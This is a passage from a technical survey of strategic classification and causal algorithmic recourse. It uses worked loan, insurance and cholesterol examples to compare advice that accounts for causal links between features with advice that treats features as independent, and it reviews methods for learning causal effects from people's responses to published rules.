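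This study also allowed no spillovers between features, since each unit of effort changed only one feature, at a fixed rate. In practice, a higher income would by itself lower a borrower's ratio of debt payments to income, but in the simulation the borrower has to spend effort on each separately.

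## Advising people which features to change

A principal can also steer people by telling those it rejects what to change. Researchers call this advice algorithmic recourse. US lenders already have to state their main reasons for refusing an application, as Fang and colleagues note, but an applicant who knows the reasons may still not know what to change.

The best advice is the set of edits that closes the person's shortfall with the least effort, the same set the agent looks for in the earlier sections. A principal can find it for the person if it knows the causal links between features and how much effort each edit takes that person. Early methods for giving such advice left out the causal links.

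### The nearest accepted profile

Those methods looked for the accepted profile closest to the applicant's own, called the nearest counterfactual explanation, and treated the differences as a list of changes to make. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argued that this list is not a plan of action, because changing one feature can change others. They proved that changing only the listed features generally produces the intended profile only if those features affect no others.

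In their example, a loan applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender adds the salary to five times the balance and requires a total of 225,000. The applicant has 200,000, and could pass with a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000 if nothing else changed. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance:

| Action | Salary | Balance | Score |
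|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75,000 | $25,000 | 200,000 |
| Earn $25,000 more | $100,000 | $32,500 | 262,500 |
| Earn $10,000 more | $85,000 | $28,000 | 225,000 |
| Add $5,000 to the balance | $75,000 | $30,000 | 225,000 |

An applicant who followed the advice to earn $100,000 would exceed the required score by 37,500 points. A $10,000 raise is enough, because each extra dollar of salary adds 1 point directly and 1.5 points through savings.

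Advice can also fail if it ignores causal links between features. In another of their examples, a team that wants a better rice harvest might be advised to move its paddy uphill, but the temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of height, which could cancel the benefit. Advice to the applicant in Plečko and colleagues' example, who spends half of any raise, can fail for the same reason.

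### Minimal interventions

Karimi and colleagues proposed searching for actions instead of profiles. Their problem is to

minimise the cost of the actions *A*, subject to the rule accepting the profile that results from *A*.

The person must also be able to carry out the actions, and the resulting profile must be realistic. Predicting that profile takes three steps, shown here for a $10,000 raise:

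1. Work out the background terms from the current features. The applicant's balance is $2,500 more than 30% of their salary.
2. Replace the equation for each edited feature with its new value, here a salary of $85,000.
3. Recalculate the features downstream. The new balance is 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

When features causally affect one another, a feature that nobody can edit directly can still change. For example, a person's credit score can rise because their savings rise. In the independent-feature model, the score would stay fixed.

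### What the two kinds of advice cost

Karimi and colleagues defined the cost of an edit as the size of the change divided by the feature's range in the data. By this measure, adding $5,000 to the balance cost about twice as much as the $10,000 raise, so a dollar of savings was about four times as costly as a dollar of salary. If that ratio had been below two, the deposit would have been the better plan, and the independent-feature model would have given the right advice.

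They also tried both methods on German credit data, using an assumed causal graph and estimating its links by linear regression. One rejected applicant was a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. The independent method's advice was to wait six years. The causal method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. Following the causal advice would take 42% less effort. Across 50 rejected people, the independent advice took on average 39% more effort than the causal advice when the lender used logistic regression, and 65% more when it used a decision tree.

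However, the cost measure favours causal advice because it counts only how far an edited feature moves, so holding a feature still adds no cost. Anyone who can hold the other features still can therefore carry out the independent plan at the same cost as before, so for them the best causal plan can't cost more than the independent one.

Fang and colleagues model edits as shifts, so cancelling an unwanted spillover takes effort. They prove that passing with links can then take less, the same or more effort than the independent-feature model predicts. For a linear rule with Euclidean costs, the effort with links is the effort without them divided by an amplification factor. With equal prices, this factor is the length of *z* divided by the length of *h*. The factor was 1.87 for the rule that scored only hypertension, where links made passing easier, and 0.76 in the example where smoking less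 led to weight gain.

The factor is the same for everyone if the same causal links apply to everyone, changing a feature by a given amount takes everyone the same effort, and no one is constrained by a limit on their edits. Accounting for the causal links then changes how much effort each group needs, but not the ratio of effort between groups.

### Effort in mortgage lending

Fang and colleagues applied both measures to 9,195 US mortgages from 2018, using a causal graph that they learned partly from the data. They trained logistic regression models to predict who would repay, and calculated the effort that each rejected person would need to be approved. Rejected women needed more effort than rejected men, even under a model trained to approve both groups at equal rates.

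They then added a penalty for any gap between the two groups' average efforts. Penalising the gap in independent effort cut that gap by more than half, with little effect on accuracy or expected credit losses. Penalising the gap in causal effort cut that gap by more than 90%, even at the smallest penalty tested, but it made predictions worse and increased expected losses.

The larger reduction may partly reflect a change of scale. If everyone's effort shrank by the same factor, the gap in averages would shrink too, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how far apart the two groups' distributions of effort are, would not change. At the smallest penalty, this statistic fell only from 0.126 to 0.108. It also varied considerably over the five runs, so the comparison is rough.

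The data contain only loans that lenders granted, so the "rejected" people are borrowers whom the model would have turned down. About 93% of all borrowers never fell 90 days behind on their payments, but the baseline model classified only 72% of borrowers correctly. At least four in five of the people it rejected must therefore have been among that 93%, and a better model would be more useful to them than advice.

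Fang and colleagues also produced five plans for one rejected applicant with an income of $92,000. Two of them were:

| Direct change | Plan with a small raise | Plan with a large raise |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +$6,980 | +$99,320 |
| Credit score | +14.4 points | +6.4 points |
| Debt-to-income ratio | −0.4 percentage points | −3.1 percentage points |
| Loan | −$1,920 | −$850 |
| Number of borrowers | +1 | +1 |
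| Calculated effort | 0.1587 | 0.1602 |

In both plans, borrowing less also lowers the ratio of the loan to the home's value, so the applicant doesn't have to change that ratio separately. But in the calculation, the plan that more than doubles the applicant's income takes only 1% more effort than the plan with a raise of $6,980 and slightly different changes elsewhere. Both plans also involve raising the applicant's credit score directly, which Karimi and colleagues class as something nobody can do. Advice that accounts for causal links is still impractical if the effort estimates and the list of possible edits are unrealistic.

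### People who can change only some features

Even a sensible list of possible edits won't suit everyone. A carer, for example, may be unable to work longer hours. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) studied how such limits affect causal advice. They simulated loan applicants with seven features, four of which could change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They then let each applicant change only a random selection of these four.

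They compared two methods. An exact search knew the graph and all its equations, and could recommend only profiles that were at least as plausible as the applicant's current one. A neural network gave advice much faster, but implausible profiles only counted against it in training. The results were:

| Features each person can change | Exact search: people who pass | Network: people who pass | Network: plausible profiles |
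|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 100% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

When people could change only one feature, most had no plausible way to pass, even with perfect knowledge of the links. The network still found ways for most of them to pass, but usually by recommending unusual combinations of features. When Budde and colleagues dropped the plausibility requirement, the exact search succeeded more often, but its success rate still fell as the limits tightened.

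Having people rank features by difficulty, rather than rule any out, did not reduce the exact search's success rate. But when the penalty for changing a feature rose steadily with its difficulty rank, the search's advice to 44% of people still included changing the feature they found hardest, compared with 61% when it ignored the rankings. A system that collects only rankings could therefore give many people advice they can't follow.

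Budde and colleagues drew all limits and preferences at random or from invented profiles, so these percentages don't estimate how many real applicants would be stuck. They also did not test independent advice. The salary example suggests that causal advice is less useful to people with tight limits. If the applicant can't earn more, the easiest plan is to add $5,000 to the balance, which the independent method also recommends.

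### Retraining after people follow the advice

If many people follow a principal's advice, its old data no longer describe the people it scores. Avasarala and colleagues model a principal that gives advice, lets people act on it, and refits its rule to the new data. The advice maximises a person's score minus a quadratic cost, and acting on it can also change the true outcome. The goal is a stable rule, which stays the same when the principal refits it.

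They prove that repeated refitting leads to a stable rule if people do not respond too strongly. Causal links that amplify edits make this condition harder to meet. In simulations with synthetic loan data, refitting settled when responses were weak but not at the three strongest levels shown. With data on credit-card clients in Taiwan, it settled within a few rounds at every level. The proof guarantees that refitting will settle only for responses more than a billion times weaker than the strongest ones tested, so it is of little use for predicting when refitting works in practice.

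Rules that anticipated people's responses had lower prediction error than a rule that ignored them, and the advantage grew as responses became stronger. This may be largely because the rules have no constant term. In this model everyone receives the same advice, so each feature shifts by the same amount for everyone, and so does the outcome. With a constant term, least squares could fully account for these shifts by changing only the constant. The principal would then need to refit only once, and people's incentives would stay the same.

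The abstract reports that accounting for causal responses reduces the incentive to game, but the experiments do not measure this. They compare rules that anticipate responses with one that does not, and never compare causal advice with advice that treats features as independent. The formulas for the outcome also look reversed. In the synthetic data, a larger loan raises the approval score and a higher income usually lowers it. In the Taiwan data, the score that people try to raise is their predicted probability of default. If the code follows these formulas, the simulated advice made people worse borrowers.

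Knowing the links can even lead to more gaming. In the earlier credit-card example, independent advice would be to pay off debt, but causal advice could be to open a second card and leave it unused. This resembles Avasarala and colleagues' example of gaming, opening dummy card accounts. To avoid this, a principal could recommend only actions that improve the true outcome, as improvement-focused causal recourse does. The principal would then need to know what affects the outcome as well as how the features affect one another.

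### Advice from a wrong graph

The main objection to causal advice is that principals rarely know the true causal graph. The experiments above do little to answer this objection, because almost all of them use the same causal model to produce the advice and to predict what happens when people follow it. None involved real applicants acting on advice. The experiments can estimate how much a correct graph would save, but they can't show how much harm would result from advice based on a wrong one.

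In the salary example, if the applicant saves only 20% of any raise instead of 30%, earning $10,000 more leaves them 5,000 points short, and they need to earn $12,500 more. Adding $5,000 to the balance works whatever the savings rate, because the balance affects no other feature. The advice to earn $25,000 more, which treats the features as independent, asks for too much but still works. Advice of this kind often asks for more than necessary when the links between features help the applicant, but it fails when the links hurt them.

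Karimi and colleagues accept the objection, but point out that it applies to any method that recommends actions. Advice that treats features as independent also relies on a causal assumption, either that no feature affects another or that people can hold features still at no cost. This is a fair reply to anyone who regards the independent-feature model as neutral, but it doesn't show that a badly estimated graph is better than none.

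A principal can also allow for uncertainty about the graph. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, 2022) describes an earlier method that estimates the causal model from data and chooses advice with a low probability of failing if the estimate is wrong. In the salary example, a principal that is confident only that the savings rate is between 20% and 40% could recommend a raise of $12,500. Like the unsure agents in the previous section, the applicant would then make a larger change than may be needed, as a safety margin.

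Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues study a different source of error, in the person's own features. Someone's income may be misreported, or their working hours may fall before they reapply. The advice that requires the least change takes a person exactly to the pass mark, so an arbitrarily small error in the wrong direction can make it fail. In tests on five datasets, errors of between a millionth and a hundredth of a standard deviation were enough. Independent advice has the same weakness.

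For a linear rule and linear links, the remedy is to calculate the advice as if the pass mark were higher. If errors in the applicant's salary and balance have a combined length of up to $500, the pass mark must rise by $500 times the length of *z*. Here *z* is (2.5, 5), so the pass mark rises by about 2,800 points and the recommended raise becomes $11,118. This raise would also protect the applicant if their true savings rate were 25%, but not if it were 20%. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assumed a known graph and did not test their method against a wrong one. With neural networks, the method worked for small errors but sometimes failed for larger ones.

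A principal could instead promise to accept anyone who follows its advice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues object that a lender would then have to lend to people it still expects to default, which could hurt both the lender and the borrowers. They suggest that the principal train its rule to rely more on features people can change and to stay close to linear around each person. This made robust advice available to more people, and it reduced accuracy by up to 3% on two of the five datasets and not at all on the other three. But features that people can easily change may also be easy to game, so a principal should check which edits such a rule would encourage.

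Even a correct graph may leave out how long effects take. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) argues that advice should account for this, and proposes including time in the cost of each action. The applicant who earns $10,000 more needs about a year to save the extra $3,000, while a $5,000 deposit counts as soon as it reaches the account. Someone who has to buy a home this spring may prefer the deposit, even if it takes more effort.

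## Estimating the links and checking that the true outcome improves

Even edits that a principal considers desirable may barely improve the outcome it cares about, such as patients' health. To check, the principal has to add the outcome to the causal graph and estimate how strongly the features affect the outcome and one another.

### Measuring improvement

The outcome goes into the graph as another point, with arrows from the features that affect it and to any features it affects. For example, if the outcome is skill, an arrow runs from it to the test score. Nobody can edit the outcome directly, but the contribution matrix gains a column *q* for it, which gives the total effect on the outcome of editing each feature by one unit. Edits *e* therefore change the outcome by *q*ᵀ*e*.

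The patient in the earlier example has three features: diet, fat lost and the fall in cholesterol. Suppose heart health, on an invented scale, improves by 1 for each point that cholesterol falls, and directly by 0.3 for each unit of better diet. A unit of better diet also lowers cholesterol by 0.4 points in total, so *q* = (0.7, 0.4, 1). If the doctor awards one point for each point that cholesterol falls, and the patient maximises the score minus half the sum of squared edits, the edits are (0.4, 0.4, 1). Heart health then improves by 1.44. The independent-feature model predicts an improvement of 1, all from medication.

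Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule brings about as

*I*(*h*) = mean outcome after people respond to *h* − mean outcome before.

Miller and colleagues say that a rule incentivises improvement if *I* is positive and gaming otherwise. Because *I* is an average, it can be positive even when a rule harms some people. If a rule improved the outcome by 3 for half the population and worsened it by 1 for the other half, *I* would be +1. They also define the measure for people with a given set of features, which would help to show who is harmed. A rule that nobody responds to counts as gaming, because its *I* is zero.

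Miller and colleagues treat exposure to the rule like a medical treatment, and *I* is the effect of that treatment. Comparing this year's mean outcome with last year's doesn't measure *I* reliably, because other things may have changed. The principal could instead apply a new rule to a random half of the population, keep the old rule for the rest, and later compare the mean outcomes. The difference shows which rule improves the outcome more, and calculating it doesn't require a causal graph. But the principal must observe everyone's outcome, and a lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

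### Why dropping non-causal features is not enough

A rule that scores only features that affect the outcome can still make the outcome worse. This restriction is also unnecessary, since the coding-test example showed that a rule can improve skill while scoring only a feature that has no effect on skill.

A car-insurance example in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (by Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod) shows both. The insurer sees whether customers own a car, drive a minivan and have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Only the licence and defensive driving make accidents less costly, each by 1 per unit. Customers who buy a car drive more defensively to protect it, by 2 units. Customers who learn to ride a motorcycle gain the licence but become more reckless, by 2 units. With quadratic costs, the results are:

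| Feature with a weight of 1 | Does the feature itself affect safety? | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | No | +2 |
| Driving a minivan | No | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | Yes | −1 |

If the insurer dropped the two non-causal features, it would be left with the only feature whose reward makes customers less safe. Whether a rule improves the true outcome depends on the total effect of the actions people take in response to it, including effects on features the principal can't see.

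### From improving rules to causal arrows

Miller and colleagues prove that a principal can't avoid causal questions by finding some clever procedure for designing rules. Suppose a procedure takes any data on features and an outcome, along with any cost function, and always finds a rule with a positive *I* if one exists. If none exists, it reports failure. Someone who knows which features are directly linked, but not which way the arrows point, could use this procedure to find the directions:

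1. Choose two linked features, A and B. Treat B as the outcome and the others as features, and add a copy of A that keeps each person's original value.
2. Set the costs so that changing A is free and changing anything else costs more than any score is worth.
3. Ask the procedure for a rule that improves B.
4. If it returns a rule, the arrow runs from A to B. If it reports failure, the arrow runs from B to A.
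5. Repeat for every linked pair.

If A affects B, some change in A raises B on average. This change is free, so a rule that accepts only people who make it will lead everyone to make it, which improves B. (The rule computes the right change from the copy, because the edit overwrites A itself.) If B affects A, changing A can't affect B, because the graph has no loops, so no rule can improve B.

In the earlier example of open-source contributions, the employer could use the procedure to look for a rule that raises programming skill when applicants can change only their contributions. The employer would then learn whether contributing makes people better programmers.

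Observational data can't in general determine the directions of the arrows in the causal graph, so a procedure that has only such data can't always find a rule that improves the true outcome, however much computing power it uses. A principal who reliably finds such rules must be using causal knowledge, which could come from experiments, assumptions or an understanding of the subject.

The result does not mean that every practical case is hard, and Miller and colleagues say that their results "are not hardness results per se". The imagined procedure has to work for every outcome and every cost function, including the artificial ones in step 2. A real principal has one outcome in mind and may already know enough about it. A teacher doesn't need a complete causal graph to know that practice improves arithmetic.

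The proof also assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the mean of the effect. Under mild conditions, this is true in many standard models, including those where each feature is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It fails if the effect equals the cause multiplied by a random number that averages zero, because changing the cause then alters the spread of the effect but not its mean.

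Miller and colleagues prove a similar result for cost functions. Some models assume that an action's cost rises with how much it improves the outcome, and that actions that don't improve it are free. Anyone who could construct such a cost function from data for any choice of outcome could also find the directions of the causal arrows. In a linear example, the costs of slightly increasing and slightly decreasing each feature show which features affect the outcome and in which direction.

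### Trying one rule at a time

A principal that can change its rule can collect new data by experiment, because each new rule leads people to change their features. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* uses these experiments to avoid the problem that Miller and colleagues identified.

Its model is linear. An effort-conversion matrix *M* gives the change in each feature per unit of each action, as in the effort graph. If the actions are direct edits to features, *M* is the transpose of the contribution matrix *C*. New people arrive in each round, and the principal sees only some of their features but learns everyone's outcome after the round. Costs are quadratic, and each action has the same effects for everyone.

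The principal can have three different goals:

- **Improving outcomes:** find the rule under which people's mean outcome is highest.
- **Predicting outcomes:** find the rule whose scores are closest to the outcomes people have after responding.
- **Estimating effects:** find the true weight of each feature in the outcome.

These goals can conflict. In the insurance example, rewarding car ownership makes people safer, but car ownership has no direct effect on safety, so its true weight is zero. Driving a minivan may help predict safety, because many parents drive minivans and drive carefully, but rewarding it makes nobody safer.

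For the first goal, the principal starts with a rule that gives every feature zero weight and records the mean outcome. It then tries one rule for each visible feature, with a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 on the rest, and records how much the mean outcome changes. The best rule has weights in proportion to these changes. This works because the improvement is linear in the weights, so the principal can predict the effect of any combination of weights from their separate effects.

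In the insurance example, the changes are +2, 0 and −1. If the weight vector can have a length of at most 1, the best rule has weights of 0.89, 0 and −0.45, and it improves safety by 2.24. The insurer doesn't need to know that defensive driving exists. But the rule charges people more for having a licence, even though the licence itself makes them safer, and part of the predicted gain comes from customers unlearning how to ride, which may not be possible. An insurer that rewarded only car ownership would improve safety by 2.

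With enough people in each round, the procedure has a high probability of finding a rule within any chosen tolerance of the best one. It needs one more round than there are visible features, and the principal can run the rounds at the same time on different groups.

Prediction is harder because the rule changes both the scores and the outcomes, and the error can have several local minima. The paper gives an efficient method for cases where the rule that predicts best when nobody responds overestimates how much responding will improve people's outcomes.

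The principal can estimate the true weights only if it can see all the features that affect the outcome. It first records how the features vary when no rule is published, then rewards each feature in turn to see how people respond. From this it calculates which rule would give the most informative data, publishes that rule, and runs an ordinary regression on the results. The method can reach any desired accuracy if people's actions, together with the natural variation in their features, cover every direction in which the features could vary.

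The paper states that when every feature is visible, the true weights achieve all three goals at once. Its formula for the best rule contradicts this when features are linked. Suppose each unit of feature 1 raises feature 2 by 1, and only feature 2 affects the outcome directly, with a weight of 1. Publishing the true weights, (0, 1), improves the outcome by 2. Publishing weights of (0.45, 0.89), which have the same length, improves it by 2.24 because they encourage more work on feature 1. The true weights still give the best predictions.

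All three methods make decisions less accurate while the principal is experimenting. They also require the principal to wait for outcomes, so they suit short-term loans better than predictions about someone's career.

### Learning by retraining

Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, show that a principal can sometimes find the true weights just by refitting its rule as people respond. In their example, a university finds that both school grades and the make of the parents' car predict success. If it rewards expensive cars, families will rent them for the visit day. Cars will then stop predicting success, so the next regression will give them less weight.

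The outcome in the model is a linear function of the features plus noise that is unrelated to them. Each person has a budget and linear costs, and so edits only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. Costs and budgets can differ between people. Edits change the real feature, so the model does not cover a student who raises an exam mark by cheating.

The principal divides people into batches. After each batch, it fits a regression to all the data so far and publishes the result as the next rule. Sometimes several sets of weights fit equally well. For example, if two features have always been identical, any way of dividing the weight between them gives the same predictions. Which set of weights the principal publishes then affects what it can learn.

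Choosing the smallest weights, a common way to break such ties, can stop the principal from learning the true weights. Suppose two features have true weights of 1 and 2, everyone starts with zero on both, and the first rule favours feature 1. Everyone edits only feature 1, and the regression correctly gives it a weight of 1. Feature 2 is still zero for everyone, so any weight on it fits the data, and the smallest is 0. Everyone in the next batch edits feature 1 again, and the principal never finds out that feature 2 is worth twice as much.

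Bechavod and colleagues instead add a large weight in directions the data haven't covered, which leads people to edit features that nobody has edited before. They prove that, with suitable batches, the rule approaches the true weights and its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of people.

They argue that a bank wouldn't want to ignore most of a customer's data to test features one at a time. Their method partly avoids this, but it can still put a large, arbitrary weight on an untested feature for a whole batch of people. It is also useful mainly when features move together almost perfectly. Otherwise an ordinary regression on old records would find the true weights, because this model has no hidden factor to bias the estimates.

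### Published rules as instruments

Hidden factors are common in practice. For example, a student's family background can affect both their test scores and how well they do at university. A regression that omits background will then attribute some of its effect to test scores, even if the scores themselves have no effect on how well the student does.

Economists often deal with this problem by using an instrument. Harris (2024), in *Causal inference under incentives*, describes an instrument as a variable that affects the treatment and is related to the outcome only through that effect. In separate work from the study of repeated scoring, Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, use the published scoring rule as the instrument. It has to meet three conditions:

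- The rule affects people's features.
- It affects their outcomes only through the features that the principal sees.
- It is unrelated to their backgrounds.

The principal can meet the third condition by varying the weights at random around a reasonable rule. Past changes to a rule may not meet this condition. If a university gave test scores more weight in the same year that it began to attract richer applicants, the effects of the two changes would be mixed.

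Suppose a university varies the weight it puts on school grades, and each extra unit of weight raises applicants' average school grade by 0.4 points and their later average college grade by 0.2 points. The estimated effect of one extra point of school grade is then 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 points of college grade. Applicants' backgrounds don't distort this estimate, because they are the same on average whether the weight is high or low.

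With several features, the principal first regresses the features on the published weights to get a matrix Ω of average responses, then regresses the outcome on the published weights to get a vector *λ*. The true weights *θ* satisfy Ω*θ* = *λ*, so the principal solves this equation for *θ*.

Harris and colleagues assume a linear outcome, quadratic costs and people who know the rule, but they let people differ in their starting features, their backgrounds and how much they gain from the same effort. If the principal varies each weight independently, their bound on the error is inversely proportional to the variance of the weights and to the square root of the number of people. Smaller variations treat people more equally, but if the principal halves the standard deviation of the weights, it needs 16 times as many people to get the same bound.

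Harris and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants based on data from 1,000 students. In the simulation, each extra point of school grades raised college grades by 0.5 points, and SAT scores had no effect. Disadvantaged applicants started with lower scores and had to work harder to raise them. Over 5,000 rounds, the instrumental method's estimates approached the true values, while ordinary regression still estimated that 100 extra SAT points raised college grades by about 0.05 points. Because Harris and colleagues chose the true values, the results don't show whether real SAT scores affect college grades.

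The second condition fails if people's responses also change a hidden feature that affects the outcome. In the insurance example, the method would estimate an effect of +2 for owning a car and −1 for having a motorcycle licence, when the true weights are 0 and +1. An insurer that can't see how defensively people drive would attribute the effects of defensive driving to the visible features.

An insurer that wants safer customers can still rely on these wrong estimates, because they match how much each reward changes safety. More generally, the rule that improves outcomes the most depends only on *λ*, which measures how the outcome responds to the published weights. A principal that wants only to improve outcomes can therefore stop after the second step.

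### Aiming for accuracy

In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld instead assume that the principal already knows which features are causal and which only correlate with the outcome. The principal wants accurate decisions, whether or not people improve.

Responses to a rule cause two kinds of prediction problem. When people edit a correlative feature, their outcomes stay the same, so the feature no longer predicts the outcome as it used to. When they edit a causal feature, their outcomes change too, and the feature's relationship with the outcome stays the same if hidden causes are independent of the feature. But people may move to values that are rare in the old data, where the principal's predictions are poor.

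The method, called CSERM, learns to predict what each person's outcome will be after they respond, and trains the classifier on those predictions. It then collects new data under each classifier and retrains. An optional term favours classifiers that move people towards values the principal knows little about.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested it on two real datasets with simulated responses and outcomes:

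| Method | Accuracy, card fraud | Accuracy, spam |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Anticipates edits but assumes fixed outcomes | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| CSERM with exploration | 87.8% | 92.7% |

On card fraud, much of the gain came from moving people to feature values where their outcomes were good, and outcomes improved for a net of about 12% of them. But average welfare, the benefit of the decision minus the cost of edits, was lower under CSERM (−0.65) than under the method that ignored responses (+0.25).

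In their spam experiment, Horowitz and Rosenfeld modified one causal feature so that a moderate amount improved the outcome and too much worsened it. The method that assumed outcomes were fixed led 7.2% of cases to change from good to bad. Its estimated accuracy was 91.2%, seven percentage points too high.

In another test, accuracy fell slowly as the principal mistook more causal features for correlative ones, or the reverse. Even with every feature misclassified, CSERM did about as well on card fraud as the method that assumed fixed outcomes, and better on spam. Dropping the misclassified features reduced accuracy more than keeping them did.

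### When causal features are enough

Góis and colleagues ask when a principal that wants accuracy should ignore non-causal features. In one of their examples, people get a good outcome if a causal feature, spread evenly between −1 and 1, is high enough. Half the population needs at least 0, and a hidden factor lowers the requirement to −0.5 for the other half. A second feature is correlated with the hidden factor but has no effect on the outcome.

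Suppose being accepted is worth 0.5 and moving the causal feature by one unit costs 1. If the principal accepts everyone who reaches 0 on the causal feature, everyone between −0.5 and 0 moves up to 0. They all then have a good outcome, whichever half they belong to, so the rule accepts 75% of people and makes no mistakes. The linear rule that is best when nobody responds would accept about 87% of people once they did respond, and would wrongly accept about 16% of the population.

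Góis and colleagues prove that there is a rule that uses only causal features and makes no errors if the hidden factor matters only within a limited range and people are willing to move out of that range. The rule still works if people later become willing to make larger changes. In the example, the causal rule is the best linear rule even when acceptance is worth only slightly more than 1/3, although it then makes some mistakes. Below 1/3, the best linear rule also uses the non-causal feature.

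People may also prefer the stricter rule if a wrong acceptance harms them later, as when a borrower defaults and loses a home. In the example, they are better off on average under the causal rule if this harm exceeds about 0.43, slightly less than the 0.5 they gain by being accepted.

When the hidden factor can matter everywhere, a causal-only rule no longer guarantees perfect accuracy. It loses the information in the non-causal features, but the relationship it relies on doesn't change, so its prediction error has an upper limit even if the principal trained it on data from before people responded. A rule that uses every feature has no such limit, because people can change the non-causal features until they are badly misleading.

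In simulations, the causal-only rule did much better than the rule with all the features when the non-causal feature was easy to edit, and slightly worse when the causal feature was easy to edit. Góis and colleagues found similar patterns using feature values from a credit dataset and simulated outcomes, with income as the causal feature and age as the non-causal one. But the credit experiment lets applicants change their age, which in reality they could only misreport.

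### Which methods allow links between features

| Work | Can one action change several features? | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Yes, in working out the outcome, but the rule sees only the direct changes | Improvement |
| *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* | Yes, in the same way for everyone | Improvement, prediction or true weights |
| Bechavod and colleagues | No | True weights |
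| Harris and colleagues | Yes, and the effects can differ between people | True weights |
| *Causal Strategic Classification* | No | Accuracy |
| Góis and colleagues | No | Accuracy |

Some methods assume that editing a feature can change the outcome but not other features. These methods could misjudge a feature that affects the outcome through other features. Bechavod and colleagues, for example, call a feature meaningful only if it has a nonzero weight in the equation for the outcome. If diet affected the heart only by lowering cholesterol, a regression that included both would give diet a weight of zero, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that diet doesn't matter.

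Following the advice to use only causal features requires knowing every path to the outcome, such as the one from a degree through income to repayment.

The two methods that learn from agents' responses and allow linked features don't recover the causal graph either, because the responses reflect both the links and the costs of editing. A principal who wants to encourage particular edits or give advice has to estimate the links separately.

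### A link that reverses the choice

Suppose a doctor wants to know how much a better diet lowers cholesterol. In the patients' records, cholesterol is 0.4 points lower for each extra unit of diet quality. But patients who eat better also exercise more, and exercise accounts for half of the difference, so the true effect of diet is 0.2 points per unit.

Costs are linear, with the same prices as before: 0.3 for a unit of better diet and 1 for lowering cholesterol by one point with a pill. The doctor's rule scores only cholesterol, and the patient is one point short:

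| | Doctor's estimate (0.4) | True effect (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Points per unit of cost, diet | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Points per unit of cost, pill | 1 | 1 |
| Cheapest way to pass | Improve diet by 2.5 units | Lower cholesterol by 1 point with the pill |
| Cost | 0.75 | 1 |

The doctor expects patients to improve their diets, but patients who know the true effect take the pill. Patients switch between the two when the effect of diet is 0.3, so a much smaller error could also lead the doctor to expect the wrong edit if the true effect were close to 0.3. Mistaking an effect of 0.4 for 0.5, or the reverse, would change how much effort the doctor expects but not which edit patients make.

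The mistake also makes the doctor overestimate how much heart health will improve. If heart health again improves by 1 for each point cholesterol falls and by another 0.3 for each unit of improvement in diet, the doctor expects an improvement of 1.75 but gets only 1. Patients who trust the doctor's estimate and improve their diet by 2.5 units lower their cholesterol by only half a point, so they don't pass. Their heart health still improves by 1.25, which is more than it does for patients who pass by taking the pill.

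The doctor could estimate the link between diet and cholesterol with an instrument, for example by offering free healthy meals to a random group of patients. If the offer improves their diet by 0.5 units on average and lowers their cholesterol by 0.1 points, then each unit of improvement in diet lowers cholesterol by 0.2 points. The offer must affect cholesterol only through diet, and the doctor has to measure diet during the trial even if the scoring rule can't use it.

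Patients may not know that a link exists. Efthymiou and colleagues assume that agents know which links exist, but accept that this may be unreasonable when there are many features. A patient who has never heard that diet affects cholesterol will take the pill, however large the true effect of diet is.
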